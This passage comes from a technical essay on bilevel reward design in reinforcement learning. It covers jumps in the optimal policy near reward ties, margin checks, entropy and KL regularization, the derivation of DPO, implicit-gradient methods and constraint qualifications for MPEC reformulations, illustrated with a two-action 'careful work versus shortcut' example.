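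The case closest to the theory involves controlling the length of a model's reasoning. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for each token above or below a target length. Without the penalty, all correct answers earn the same reward, whatever their length, so even a small penalty can determine the length. But missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, which is not small compared with 1. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic quantitative tests.

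### The regions of reward space

In a finite MDP, we can describe exactly where the jumps are. A policy's occupancy measure m(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The expected return is the sum of m(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in m, although it is not linear in the policy's action probabilities. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma et al., 2024) uses this linearity to turn the lower level into a linear program.

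The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, the higher-dimensional version of a polygon. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, as *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) notes. A linear function on a polytope is largest at a corner or, when several corners tie, on the whole edge or face that joins them.

A deterministic policy π is therefore optimal exactly when

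Σ ( m_π(s, a) − m_π′(s, a) ) r(s, a) ≥ 0 for every deterministic policy π′.

The policy π is optimal when r satisfies a finite list of linear inequalities, so the rewards that make π optimal form a region with flat sides. The corresponding regions in the space of x also have flat sides if r_x is linear in x, with or without a constant term, but the sides can be curved if r_x is a neural network.

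The set of optimal occupancy measures does not change while x stays inside one region. So if f is continuous and depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure, the designer's loss can jump only at a boundary between regions. In the two-action example, the boundary is the single point 0.3, and the regions are the intervals on either side of it.

*Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (Hidajat, 2026) studies these regions for a learner whose losses change over time. Rewards can move arbitrarily far within a region without changing the optimal policy, but a tiny step across a boundary can replace it completely, as raising the bonus from 0.299 to 0.301 does. The distance between two rewards is therefore a poor guide to how much their optimal policies differ.

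Hidajat measures how much return the old policy gives up under the new reward after a crossing. This amount is at most the size of the change in reward times the distance between the two occupancy measures, so it goes to zero as the step shrinks. At x = 0.31, a policy that keeps taking the shortcut gives up only 0.01 of return, but its loss to the designer is 1.155, compared with 0.155 for careful work. At a boundary, policies that the designer may rate very differently have almost the same return, so a plot of return during training can look smooth even where the objective jumps.

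### When continuity holds for every loss

Suppose the response set S(x) is non-empty and compact for every x. Chen, Xu and Zhang (2023) show in *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* that the optimistic objective φ_o is then continuous for every continuous f if and only if S(x) is continuous in x.

Continuity of the response set here means continuity in the Hausdorff distance. Two sets are within distance d if every point of each is within d of some point of the other. In the two-action example, the shortcut (p = 0) belongs to S(0.3) but is at distance 1 from S(x) for every bonus x > 0.3, so the response set is not continuous at x = 0.3.

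The condition is necessary in a finite MDP. By Berge's theorem, the response set can be discontinuous only if a tiny change in reward removes some policy π₀ from it. If f is the distance from π₀, then φ_o is zero at the tie but stays above some positive number at rewards arbitrarily close to it.

The condition is very hard to meet without regularization. A finite MDP has only finitely many possible sets of optimal policies, and S(x) cannot change continuously from one to another. If x ranges over an interval or any other connected set, S(x) is therefore continuous only if it is the same for every x, in which case the designer cannot influence the policy. So if the designer has any influence, the objective jumps for some continuous loss.

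The designer's actual loss may still be continuous. If f were minus the return under r_x itself, the objective in the two-action example would be −max(x, 0.3), which has no jump. The theorem gives the condition under which continuity is guaranteed for all losses. To check a particular loss, one has to compare the tied policies.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the failure with a one-dimensional problem from Lucchetti and colleagues (1987). The upper-level loss is x² + y², and the lower level minimizes xy over y between 0 and 1. The response is y = 0 for positive x and y = 1 for negative x, so as x approaches zero, the loss tends to 0 from the right but to 1 from the left. Gradient descent with small steps from x = −1 moves x toward zero and ends with a loss near 1, although any small positive x would give a loss near 0.

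The lower level here is linear in y and therefore convex, so convexity does not prevent jumps. The two-action example has the same lower level, with y as the probability of the shortcut and x measured from 0.3.

Continuity doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will find a good reward either. Chen and colleagues construct a problem with a strictly convex lower level in which the designer's objective is the parabola (x + 1)²/2, but a broad class of gradient methods stays at x = 0 for any number of steps fixed in advance. The lower-level variable is a long chain of coordinates, all starting at zero, and each gradient step can reach only one more of them. The loss depends only on the second half of the chain, so an algorithm that stops before reaching that half computes only zero gradients with respect to x.

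### How bad it can get

Bolte and colleagues show that any lower semicontinuous function that is finite on a closed, non-empty set and plus infinity elsewhere is the optimistic objective φ_o of some two-level problem in which both levels are infinitely differentiable. In general two-level problems, smoothness of both levels therefore guarantees little about the designer's objective, which could jump at many points rather than at one known point.

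In their construction for polynomials, the lower level chooses a number t and some auxiliary variables, and the designer's loss is t. The lower-level objective is a polynomial that is never negative and can reach zero only when the point (x, t) lies on the graph of the desired function or is a limit of such points. At a lower-level optimum, (x, t) must therefore be one of these points, and favorable tie-breaking selects the lowest t if there are several. With bounded lower-level variables, this produces every lower semicontinuous function that is bounded on bounded sets and has a graph described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. Bolte and colleagues get the same functions even when the lower level is linear over a compact convex set.

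Polynomial problems are also hard to solve. Deciding whether the designer can achieve a loss below a given number is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even when the polynomials have degree at most five and the lower-level variables are bounded. Solving a problem in NP means deciding whether some object exists that passes an easy test. For a problem in Σ₂ᵖ, one must decide whether some x exists such that every y passes an easy test, which most complexity theorists believe is strictly harder.

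The proof uses a puzzle in which one is given a list of numbers and a range, and must decide whether the range contains an integer that no selection from the list adds up to. For the numbers 1, 2 and 5 and the range from 2 to 5, the answer is yes, because no selection adds up to 4. With long lists of large numbers, one has to find a candidate and also rule out every selection. In the two-level version, the designer proposes the candidate and the lower level searches for a selection that matches it.

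A typical reward learning problem is probably better behaved. A finite MDP has finitely many regions, and under the conditions above the objective is continuous inside each one. A linear program can also check in polynomial time whether a given policy is optimal for a given reward. If f is easy to evaluate too, this removes the second layer of difficulty, and the problem is generally in NP. It can still be hard, and Wu and colleagues cite a proof that reward design is NP-hard.

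*Bilevel gradient methods and the Morse parametric qualification condition* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2025) describes a class of problems with continuous variables that lies between the strongly convex case and the worst cases. In this class, the matrix of second derivatives is invertible wherever the lower-level gradient is zero. As x varies, the minima, maxima and saddle points then move smoothly and keep their number and type. The paper proves that for a generic lower level built from polynomial equations and inequalities, this condition holds for all x in an open dense set. Even then, the global minimum can switch from one smoothly moving local minimum to another, so jumps remain possible.

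This result doesn't directly cover reinforcement learning at temperature zero. The return in a one-step decision is linear in the action probabilities, so its second derivatives are all zero. The theory also assumes that the lower-level problem has no constraints.

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) also provides some informal evidence from practice. Its authors train policies that adapt to new rewards without further training. They describe the map from rewards to optimal policies as usually continuous, apart from sparse jumps, and say they have not seen the contrived exceptions in practice. They offer this as motivation for their method and did not measure it. The description fits the picture of regions and boundaries, but a designer can't use it to predict whether a particular search will end near a boundary.

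### Checking the margin

Listing all the regions is impractical, because 20 states with two actions each already allow about a million deterministic policies. A designer can instead check the rewards that the upper-level search actually visits. The quantity to compute is the margin in each state:

margin(s) = Q*(s, best action) − Q*(s, second-best action).

If no reward changes by more than δ, no optimal value moves by more than δ/(1 − γ), so the margin shrinks by at most twice that. The best action therefore remains best as long as

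δ < (1 − γ) · margin(s) / 2.

Only states that the optimal policy can reach matter, since a switch elsewhere does not affect behavior. At γ = 0.99, a margin of 0.1 guarantees no jump only for reward changes smaller than 0.0005. This bound is often too pessimistic, because changes that raise all actions' values equally don't change which action is best.

The check has three steps:

1. For every reward visited, compute the optimal values and find the smallest margin among the states the policy reaches.
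2. Compare the change to the next reward with the limit above. If it is smaller, the search has not crossed a boundary between the two.
3. Where it is larger, substitute the second-best action in the states with small margins and compute f again. If the loss barely changes, the near-tie is harmless.

A designer with limited time should check early decisions first. Hidajat shows that a wrong action at the last step loses its margin once, while a wrong first action that leads to an equally large error at each of H steps loses H times as much.

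A search in the two-action example that lowers the bonus from 0.6 would produce these numbers:

| Bonus x | Margin | Loss from careful work | Loss from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 1.175 |
| 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.155 | 1.155 |

The designer's loss improves at every step while the margin shrinks to zero. A reward drawn at random almost never produces an exact tie, but the upper-level search does not draw rewards at random. When the loss penalizes changes to the reward, the smallest penalty for obtaining a given policy is usually at the edge of that policy's region.

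Wu and colleagues look for a reward in the interior of the region instead. In their model, the designer distributes a limited budget of extra reward over certain states, and the designer's payoff depends only on the resulting behavior. They prove that an interior reward can achieve the best optimistic payoff whenever the designer can reach that payoff without using the whole budget. In the two-action example, the bonus itself adds to the loss, so moving to the interior raises the loss slightly.

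Neural networks only estimate the optimal values, and the estimated margins can be very noisy. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) examines DQN, an algorithm that trains a network to predict the values of actions. In a typical run on Atari games, a single gradient update changed the highest-valued action in about 10 percent of states. Much of this switching may be unnecessary, but reducing it sometimes made performance worse, so a switch does not by itself indicate harm. A sensible precaution is to estimate margins with several independently trained networks and treat any margin smaller than their disagreement as a tie.

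For language models, near-ties between individual tokens are very common and mostly reflect different ways to phrase the same thing, so a more useful check is to sample many responses to each prompt and look for pairs with almost the same learned reward but very different values of f.

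## Making the optimal policy unique with entropy or KL regularization

A designer who checks margins can avoid rewards close to a tie, but adding an entropy bonus or a KL penalty to the lower level removes the ties. At any temperature above zero, each reward has exactly one optimal policy, which varies smoothly with the reward, so the designer's objective no longer changes abruptly. The best reward can still change abruptly, though, and a reward that works well at one temperature may work badly at another.

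### Why the optimum is unique

In a one-step problem with a KL penalty, the policy optimizer maximizes

Σ π(a) r(a) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Consider the policy

π\*(a) = π_ref(a) e^(r(a)/τ) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(b) e^(r(b)/τ),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(a) = τ log( π\*(a) / π_ref(a) ) + τ log Z.

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

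τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimal policy. An entropy bonus is equivalent, up to a constant, to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. The reference policy has to give every action some probability, because an action with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under π\*, no matter how high its reward is.

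For longer tasks with an entropy bonus, a smooth version of the maximum goes into the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ τ log Σ e^(Q(s′, a′)/τ) ].

Applying the right-hand side to any two candidate solutions shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times its original value, so the equation has exactly one solution. Choosing the policy at each state is then a one-step problem with Q in place of the reward, and the optimal policy is a softmax of Q/τ. This argument works even though the return isn't concave in the policy.

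When each reward has only one optimal policy, the optimistic and pessimistic problems are identical. If f is continuous and x ranges over a compact set, a best reward exists. A softmax network with finite weights can now represent the optimal policy, since no action needs a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

### How fast the policy can change

Xu proves a bound on how much the policy moves. Suppose two rewards differ by at most δ for every state and action. Then in each state, the probabilities that the two optimal policies give to any set of actions differ by at most

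δ / (2τ(1 − γ)).

The proof has two steps. First, the optimal values change by at most δ/(1 − γ), as they do without regularization. Second, if the values change by at most D, a softmax at temperature τ shifts in probability by at most D/(2τ). Xu states the result for an entropy bonus and a fixed weighting of several reward models, which includes a single model as a special case. The proof also works for a KL penalty, because a fixed reference policy adds the same term to the values under both rewards.

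The constant grows as 1/τ. At γ = 0.99, it is 500 for τ = 0.1 and 5,000 for τ = 0.01. Since probabilities can't differ by more than 1, the bound is uninformative once the rewards differ by 2τ(1 − γ), which is only 0.0002 for τ = 0.01.

For one-step problems, the constant can't be improved. When two actions tie, raising one's reward by a small δ and lowering the other's by δ changes each action's probability by almost exactly δ/(2τ). In the two-action example at τ = 0.01, raising the bonus from 0.29 to 0.31 raises the probability of careful work from 0.27 to 0.73. At τ = 0.001, the same change raises it from almost 0 to almost 1.

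A positive temperature rules out discontinuous jumps, but a policy can still change so abruptly that the distinction hardly matters. Xu's experiments used a KL weight of 0.001. At that weight, if we treat each response as a single action, the bound allows a reward change of 0.002 to produce a completely different policy.

### Direct preference optimization

The formula for r(a) above makes it possible to eliminate the reward. Rafailov and colleagues used it in 2023 to develop DPO. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses A and B to the same prompt, so the term τ log Z cancels:

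P(A preferred to B) = σ( τ log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − τ log[π(B)/π_ref(B)] ).

This probability depends only on the policy, so training can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The fitted policy is automatically optimal for the reward it implies, which leaves no lower-level problem to solve.

Shen and colleagues derive the DPO form from their two-level preference problem under three conditions:

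- Each decision has a single step.
- The lower level has a KL penalty toward a fixed reference policy, with τ above zero.
- The policy is tabular, meaning that it has a separate adjustable probability for every response to every prompt.

With several steps, each state contributes its own value term, and these terms generally do not cancel. They do cancel if transitions are deterministic, γ is 1, and both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end. Token-by-token text generation with a language model meets these conditions.

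The reward class also has to be flexible enough. If the reward can only be a multiple of the response's length, most policies are not optimal for any permitted reward, so a search over all policies solves a different problem from a search over the permitted rewards. Conversely, if the policy is a neural network, DPO searches only the rewards whose optimal policies the network can represent.

The temperature τ strongly affects the resulting policy. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.9 and the reference policy treats the two equally. The odds of A over B under the fitted policy are 9^(1/τ), which is 9 to 1 at τ = 1 but about 3.5 billion to 1 at τ = 0.1. If every label favors A, the tabular loss keeps falling as the odds grow, so no best policy exists at any temperature. Labels are always one-sided like this when a pair has only one. Ordinary reward fitting has the same problem.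 When the set of rewards is unbounded, a best reward may not exist even if each reward has a unique optimal policy.

### The best bonus at each temperature

The same change of variables solves the two-action example. With an entropy bonus, a policy that works carefully with probability p is optimal for the bonus

x = 0.3 + τ log( p / (1 − p) ).

Substituting this into the designer's loss leaves a function of p alone:

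0.15 + 0.5τ log( p / (1 − p) ) + 1 − p.

Its derivative is zero when p(1 − p) = 0.5τ. For τ below 0.5, this equation has two solutions, a local minimum with p above one half and a local maximum with p below one half. The designer still has to compare the loss at the local minimum with the loss at x = 0, the edge of the permitted range.

| Temperature τ | Best bonus x | Probability of careful work | Loss |
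|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.308 | 99.9% | 0.154 |
| 0.01 | 0.353 | 99.5% | 0.181 |
| 0.1 | 0.589 | 95% | 0.347 |
| 0.3 | 0.747 | 82% | 0.557 |
| 0.48 | 0.495 | 60% | 0.647 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 35% | 0.648 |

As the temperature τ rises, the best bonus first increases, because a more random policy needs a larger reward gap to produce careful work most of the time. It then falls, because raising the bonus does less to make careful work more frequent. Between τ = 0.48 and τ = 0.49 it suddenly drops to zero. The loss barely changes across this drop, but careful work becomes much less frequent.

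A change in the designer's priorities can have the same effect at a fixed temperature. Suppose τ = 0.1 and the loss is wx + (1 − p), where the weight w has been 0.5 so far. When w rises from 1.71 to 1.72, the best bonus drops from 0.43 to 0, and the probability of careful work falls from 78 to 5 percent.

In both cases the policy varies smoothly with the bonus, and the designer's objective is continuous. But because the policy follows an S-shaped curve, the objective can have two separate minima, and a tiny change in the data can switch which one is lower. Regularizing the lower level only partly fixes the first two forms of ill-posedness. It guarantees a solution on a compact set and removes ambiguity from ties, but two very different rewards can still be equally good. It does not fix the third form, because the solution can still jump when the data changes slightly.

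### Differentiating through the optimal policy

Most problems have no convenient change of variables, so algorithms adjust x by following the gradient of the designer's objective. By the chain rule, this gradient is

∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂π)(dπ\*/dx),

and the difficult part is dπ\*/dx, the change in the optimal policy. In the two-action example, dp/dx = p(1 − p)/τ, so the gradient is 0.5 − p(1 − p)/τ.

At temperature zero, gradient descent from x = 0.2 lowered the bonus to 0. At τ = 0.1, the gradient at x = 0.2 is about −1.5, and descent with small steps reaches the optimum at 0.589. At τ = 0.01, the gradient at x = 0.2 is +0.495, almost the same as without regularization, and descent again fails. It succeeds only from starting points above about 0.247, compared with 0.011 at τ = 0.1. A designer who wants a low final temperature could start at τ = 0.1 and lower it gradually, adjusting the bonus along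 the way.

Chakraborty and colleagues compute the derivative in PARL with a standard technique called implicit differentiation. Let θ be the policy parameters and V(x, θ) the return. At an optimum the gradient of V with respect to θ is zero. This has to remain true as x changes, so differentiating the equation with respect to x gives

dθ\*/dx = −(∂²V/∂θ²)⁻¹ (∂²V/∂θ∂x).

The formula requires the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, to be invertible. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that its eigenvalues stay away from zero and that the optimal θ is unique. They also assume a Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, which means the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the value gap.

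Their lower level has no entropy or KL term, and without one the two-action example violates these assumptions. Let p = σ(θ). For x above 0.3, the return keeps rising as θ grows, so no finite θ is optimal. The ratio of the squared gradient to the value gap is p²(1 − p)(x − 0.3), which goes to zero as p approaches 1, so no fixed positive multiple of the gap bounds the squared gradient from below. At x = 0.3 the return is constant in θ, so its second derivative is zero everywhere.

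Chakraborty and colleagues argue in an appendix that softmax policies meet the eigenvalue condition under a standard assumption about the features. But their formula for the Hessian omits the term from differentiating the distribution of trajectories. With a constant nonzero reward, for example, the formula generally gives a nonzero matrix even though every policy has the same return. Their experiments also train the policy with soft actor-critic, which adds an entropy bonus, at an initial temperature of 0.1, so the sample savings they report are evidence more about a regularized method than about the unregularized problem in their theory.

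Adding entropy makes the formula valid in the example. The optimum is finite, at θ\* = (x − 0.3)/τ. The second derivative there is −τp(1 − p) and the mixed derivative is p(1 − p), so dθ\*/dx = 1/τ. The calculation can still be numerically delicate because, at τ = 0.01 and x = 0.6, it divides a number near 10⁻¹³ by one near 10⁻¹⁵.

Yang and colleagues avoid the Hessian by starting from the softmax form of the optimal policy. Write V(s) for the optimal regularized value of a state. Then

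log π\*(a | s) = ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) / τ.

Differentiating the policy only requires differentiating Q and V. Yang and colleagues prove that the derivative of V(s) is the expected discounted sum of reward derivatives when the optimal policy runs from s. The derivative of Q(s, a) is the same except that the first action is a. An algorithm can therefore estimate both by running the policy and adding up derivatives of the reward model. In the two-action example, the derivative of Q is 1 for careful work and 0 for the shortcut, and the derivative of V is p, so the derivative of log p is (1 − p)/τ, which agrees with the formula above.

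The methods differ mainly in what they assume about the lower level:

| Method | Regularization | Main assumption | Derivatives used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | None in the theory | Unique optimum, PL inequality, invertible Hessian | First and second |
| Yang and colleagues | Entropy, τ > 0 | Finite states and actions, bounded and smooth rewards | First only |
| Shen and colleagues, value penalty | Optional | All optimal policies for x give the return the same derivative in x | First only |

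Shen and colleagues replace the optimality constraint with a penalty, so they never differentiate the policy. When τ > 0, the optimal policy is unique and their condition holds automatically. None of the three methods assumes that the lower level is strongly convex in the policy, although invertibility plays a similar role in PARL. All three have convergence guarantees, but only to points where the gradient is close to zero, and the reward found there may not be the best one.

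Yang and colleagues tested their method on Atari games and simulated robots, with five runs per task. On the game BeamRider, its policies scored about 8,460 on the true reward, with a large standard deviation of about 2,000. Policies from the 2017 method, which alternates between fitting the reward and training the policy, scored 6,125. Surprisingly, the new method's learned reward predicted preferences with only about 54 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for the older method.

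Yang and colleagues attribute this to the second term of the gradient, which explores rewards that lead to better policies instead of only fitting the labels. This is plausible, but a reward that predicts preferences only slightly better than chance is a poor description of what people want. Its success may depend on the optimizer and temperature it was trained with, but the experiment did not test this.

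### When the temperature goes to zero

For a fixed reward, a tiny temperature τ makes the optimal policy unique and barely changes the problem, but it breaks ties without regard to the designer's loss. As τ approaches zero, the policy converges to one of the tied policies. In a one-step problem with an entropy bonus, this limit is uniform over the tied actions. With a KL penalty in the same problem, the limit divides the probability among them in proportion to π_ref, so Xu describes the penalty as a tie-breaker toward the base model.

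In the two-action example, this does little harm. At a bonus of x = 0.3, the policy works carefully half the time at every positive temperature, which gives a loss of 0.65 instead of the optimistic 0.15. But a slightly larger bonus avoids the tie. For small τ, the best bonus is about 0.3 + τ log(2/τ), and both the bonus and the loss approach their optimistic values as τ goes to 0.

The same holds whenever a small change to the reward makes the favorable policy the only optimal one. At a low enough temperature, the regularized policy under the changed reward is close to the favorable policy, so the designer can get arbitrarily close to the optimistic loss.

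*On Stability in Optimistic Bilevel Optimization* (Royset, 2026) gives an example where no such reward exists. The designer chooses x between 0 and 1, the lower level chooses y between −1 and 1, and the designer's loss is (y + ½)x. The lower-level objective is always zero, so every y is optimal for every x. The optimistic solution is x = 1 and y = −1, with a loss of −½.

Adding y²/ν to the lower-level objective, where ν is a large number, makes y = 0 the only optimal response, however large ν is. The designer's loss becomes x/2, so the best choice is x = 0, with a loss of 0. As ν grows, the added term vanishes, but the solution stays at x = 0 and never approaches the optimistic one.

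Royset's example can be restated with policies. Let y be the probability of action a minus the probability of action b, and suppose the two actions earn the same reward for every x. An entropy bonus then gives y = 0 at every positive temperature. A KL penalty instead gives the reference policy's value of y, so the designer chooses x = 1 if that value is below −½ and x = 0 if it is above. The reference policy thus determines which reward the designer chooses, even when the penalty's weight is negligible.

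If the optimizer used in practice returns the uniform policy, the regularized answer, x = 0, is the right choice. The optimistic designer counts on y = −1, although nothing in the lower level favors it. Even a small regularizer is a substantive assumption about how ties are broken, and it should match how the actual training run breaks them.

Royset recovers the optimistic solution by letting the response fall slightly short of the regularized optimum and penalizing the shortfall. The response y = −1 falls short by 1/ν, so at √ν per unit, its penalty is 1/√ν. For ν ≥ 4, x = 1 and y = −1 are optimal in this modified problem, and the loss approaches −½ as ν grows.

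### What the temperature costs

At τ = 0.1, the lowest achievable loss in the two-action example is 0.347, more than twice the optimistic loss. Most of the increase comes from the larger bonus, and the rest comes from the policy still taking the shortcut 5 percent of the time.

An entropy bonus can do much more harm when there are many bad actions. Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and 9,999 others have a reward of 0. The optimal policy picks the good response with probability 0.69 at τ = 0.1, but only 0.015 at τ = 0.2. Xu makes the related point that a language model with a softmax policy may produce subtly flawed or fabricated text if that text's reward is close to the best.

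A KL penalty avoids this if the reference policy rarely produces bad responses, but it can also limit other behavior that the reference policy rarely shows. If the reference policy works carefully once in a thousand times and τ is 0.1, even the largest permitted bonus, x = 1, raises the probability of careful work to only 52 percent.

Sometimes the designer wants a random policy, such as one that does careful work on half of the tasks. No bonus can reliably produce this policy at temperature zero. With entropy regularization at any positive temperature, a bonus of x = 0.3 gives exactly p = 0.5. At low temperatures, however, small errors in the bonus can change p substantially. At τ = 0.01, an error of 0.01 changes p to 0.27 or 0.73.

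Moving a reward between temperatures causes a further problem. The table shows the designer's loss when a bonus chosen for one temperature goes into training at another:

| Bonus | Loss at τ = 0.01 | Loss at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.353 (best at τ = 0.01) | 0.181 | 0.547 |
| 0.589 (best at τ = 0.1) | 0.294 | 0.347 |
| 0 (best at τ = 0.49) | 1.000 | 0.953 |

The bonus chosen for τ = 0.01 is just large enough for a nearly deterministic policy. With the same bonus at τ = 0.1, the policy takes the shortcut 37 percent of the time. The bonus chosen for τ = 0.1 still produces careful work at τ = 0.01, but it is larger than necessary.

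With a fixed reference policy, the optimal policy depends only on the ratio of the reward to the temperature. A team that raises the temperature can therefore restore the old behavior by multiplying the reward by the same factor. In the two-action example, keeping the probability of careful work at 99.5 percent when τ rises from 0.01 to 0.1 requires a bonus of 0.83. Anyone who shares a learned reward should also share the temperature and the reference policy, because the reward alone does not determine the behavior.

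## Writing policy optimality as constraints, and why standard regularity conditions fail

A designer who wants exactly optimal policies cannot use an entropy bonus to remove ties. General-purpose optimization software can search over rewards and policies together, but it accepts only equations and inequalities, so the designer has to rewrite the requirement π ∈ S(x) in that form. At every feasible pair of reward and policy, both standard ways of doing this violate the regularity condition that many solvers rely on.

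### The linear program behind a decision process

In a finite MDP, it is again easiest to describe a policy by its occupancy measure m(s, a), its discounted count of each action in each state. Let ρ(s) be the probability of starting in state s, and P(s | s′, a′) the probability of moving to s after action a′ in state s′. The policy optimizer then solves a linear program:

maximize Σ m(s, a) r_x(s, a) over m ≥ 0, subject to

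Σ_a m(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) m(s′, a′) for every state s.

In the equation, every visit to s is either a start or an arrival from another step. Any m that satisfies these constraints comes from a policy, which takes each action in s with probability proportional to m(s, a).

Every linear program has a dual, a second program that bounds the first. Here the dual has one variable V(s) per state and minimizes Σ ρ(s) V(s), subject to each action's shortfall

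w(s, a) = V(s) − r_x(s, a) − γ E[ V(s′) ]

being at least zero. If V is the optimal value function, the shortfall is the return lost by taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards.

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions link the two programs. A pair (m, V) is optimal exactly when m and V satisfy their own constraints and

m(s, a) w(s, a) = 0 for every state and action.

This last condition is called complementarity. It means that the policy uses only actions with no shortfall. In the two-action example there is one state, and the whole system is

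V ≥ x, V ≥ 0.3, 0 ≤ p ≤ 1, p(V − x) = 0, (1 − p)(V − 0.3) = 0.

At x = 0.5, careful work must have no shortfall, because otherwise both probabilities would be zero. So V = 0.5 and p = 1.

### Two encodings

The KKT encoding minimizes f over x, m and V together, with the conditions above as constraints. The result is an MPEC in which m or w must be zero for each state-action pair. *Deliberate Practice* (2026), which plans how a robot should use a limited amount of practice, describes this encoding and notes that mixed-integer programming can solve the MPEC by searching over which of the two is zero for each pair. With 20 states and two actions, there are 40 pairs and about a trillion combinations before the solver rules any out.

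The products m · w are a problem only because the reward and the policy are both unknown. In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) infer rewards from an expert's recorded behavior, so they can estimate m from the data. The optimality conditions are then linear in the remaining unknowns, and the rewards that explain the expert's behavior form a polyhedron that can be searched with linear programming. A designer who anticipates the policy must still treat m as unknown.

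The other encoding uses a single inequality. Write V\*(x) for the best achievable return under r_x and J(x, π) for the return of π. The policy is optimal exactly when its value gap satisfies

V\*(x) − J(x, π) ≤ 0.

In the two-action example this is max(x, 0.3) − px − 0.3(1 − p) ≤ 0.

Zemkoho and Zhou (2020), in *Theoretical and Numerical Comparison of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker and Value Function Reformulations*, found that neither reformulation was better overall in theory. The value-gap form always has the same local and global solutions as the two-level problem, whereas the KKT form needs extra assumptions to guarantee this. But the value-gap form uses V\*, which is often not differentiable and requires solving the lower level again for each x. In their experiments with Newton-type methods, the value-gap form was generally faster and more accurate. These experiments used mostly standard test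 problems, so they are weak evidence about large MDPs.

V\* can also be smooth everywhere except at the optimum. In the two-action example, V\*(x) = max(x, 0.3) has its only kink at the optimal bonus, x = 0.3.

### The condition that always fails

The Mangasarian-Fromovitz constraint qualification (MFCQ) applies to a single feasible point. Write each inequality as g ≤ 0, and call it active if g = 0 at that point. MFCQ holds if the gradients of the equality constraints are linearly independent and there is a direction that

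- leaves every equality constraint unchanged to first order, and
- strictly lowers every active inequality constraint.

If MFCQ holds at a local optimum, Lagrange multipliers exist there and form a bounded set. A multiplier measures how much the best loss would change if the constraint were slightly looser. Many algorithms need bounded multipliers for their convergence guarantees.

In the KKT encoding, each complementary pair (u, v) must satisfy u ≥ 0, v ≥ 0 and uv ≤ 0, so at least one of u and v is zero.

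- If u = 0 and v > 0, the direction has to raise u to satisfy u ≥ 0 strictly. But raising u also raises uv, which the direction has to lower.
- If v = 0 and u > 0, the same argument applies with the roles exchanged.
- If both are zero, the derivative of uv is zero in every direction, so no direction lowers it.

MFCQ therefore fails at every feasible point. Replacing uv ≤ 0 with uv = 0 doesn't help, because a direction that raises u still changes the product when v > 0, and the product's gradient is still zero when u = v = 0.

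MFCQ also fails for the value-gap encoding, because every feasible point already minimizes the gap over valid policies. MFCQ requires a direction that strictly lowers the gap and every active constraint on the policy. A small step in that direction would reach a valid policy with a negative gap, which is impossible because that policy would earn more than the best achievable return. At x = 0.5, for example, the gap is 0.2(1 − p), so at p = 1 only a probability above 1 could lower it.

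Other encodings fail for the same reason. Ouattara and Aswani (2016), in *Duality Approach to Bilevel Programs with a Convex Lower Level*, replace the best return with a dual bound, which in an MDP would give Σ ρ(s) V(s) ≤ Σ m(s, a) r_x(s, a). The left side is never smaller than the right, so every feasible point again minimizes the constraint function. Ouattara and Aswani recover a constraint qualification only by adding regularization. Xu and Ye (2019), in *Relaxed constant positive linear dependence constraint qualification and its application*, point out that imposing the KKT conditions and the value-gap inequality together doesn't restore MFCQ either. *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints* (2026) reports the problem for a task close to reward learning, and uses the value-gap form to prove that solutions exist and the KKT form to characterize them.

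The lower-level problem is an ordinary linear program that the policy optimizer can solve easily. MFCQ fails only when that program's optimality conditions become constraints in the designer's problem. Allowing each complementarity product to reach some small positive number would restore strictly feasible points, but it would also admit slightly suboptimal policies.

### The tie at the optimum

When MFCQ fails, multipliers may still exist, but the usual theorem can't guarantee them. To see what happens at a particular solution, we have to look at its complementary pairs. A pair satisfies strict complementarity if exactly one member is zero. The nonzero member is then free to vary, and near that solution the pair acts like an ordinary equality constraint.

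Strict complementarity fails at the optimistic optimum of the two-action example, where x = 0.3, p = 1 and the value V is 0.3. The shortcut has both probability 0 and shortfall 0 there. Such ties are likely whenever the designer's loss penalizes changes to the reward.

Two small moves from this point keep the policy optimal. The bonus can rise while p stays at 1, or p can fall while the bonus stays at 0.3. Lowering the bonus even slightly is not a small move, because p would drop from 1 to 0. Let A be the rate at which the designer's loss changes as the bonus rises, and B the rate as the shortcut becomes more likely. With the loss 0.5x + (1 − p), A = 0.5 and B = 1, so both moves raise the loss and the point is a local optimum.

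MPEC theory has several notions of a stationary point, a point that passes a first-order test for being a local optimum. They differ only in the signs they allow for A and B when both members of a pair are zero:

| Notion | Requirement | Example loss | A and B | Small move that lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (S) | Neither is negative | 0.5x + (1 − p) | 0.5 and 1 | None |
| Mordukhovich (M) | Both are positive, or at least one is zero | −0.5x | −0.5 and 0 | Raise the bonus |
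| Clarke (C) | They don't have opposite signs | −0.5x + p | −0.5 and −1 | Either move |
| Weak (W) | None | 0.5x + p | 0.5 and −1 | Use the shortcut more |

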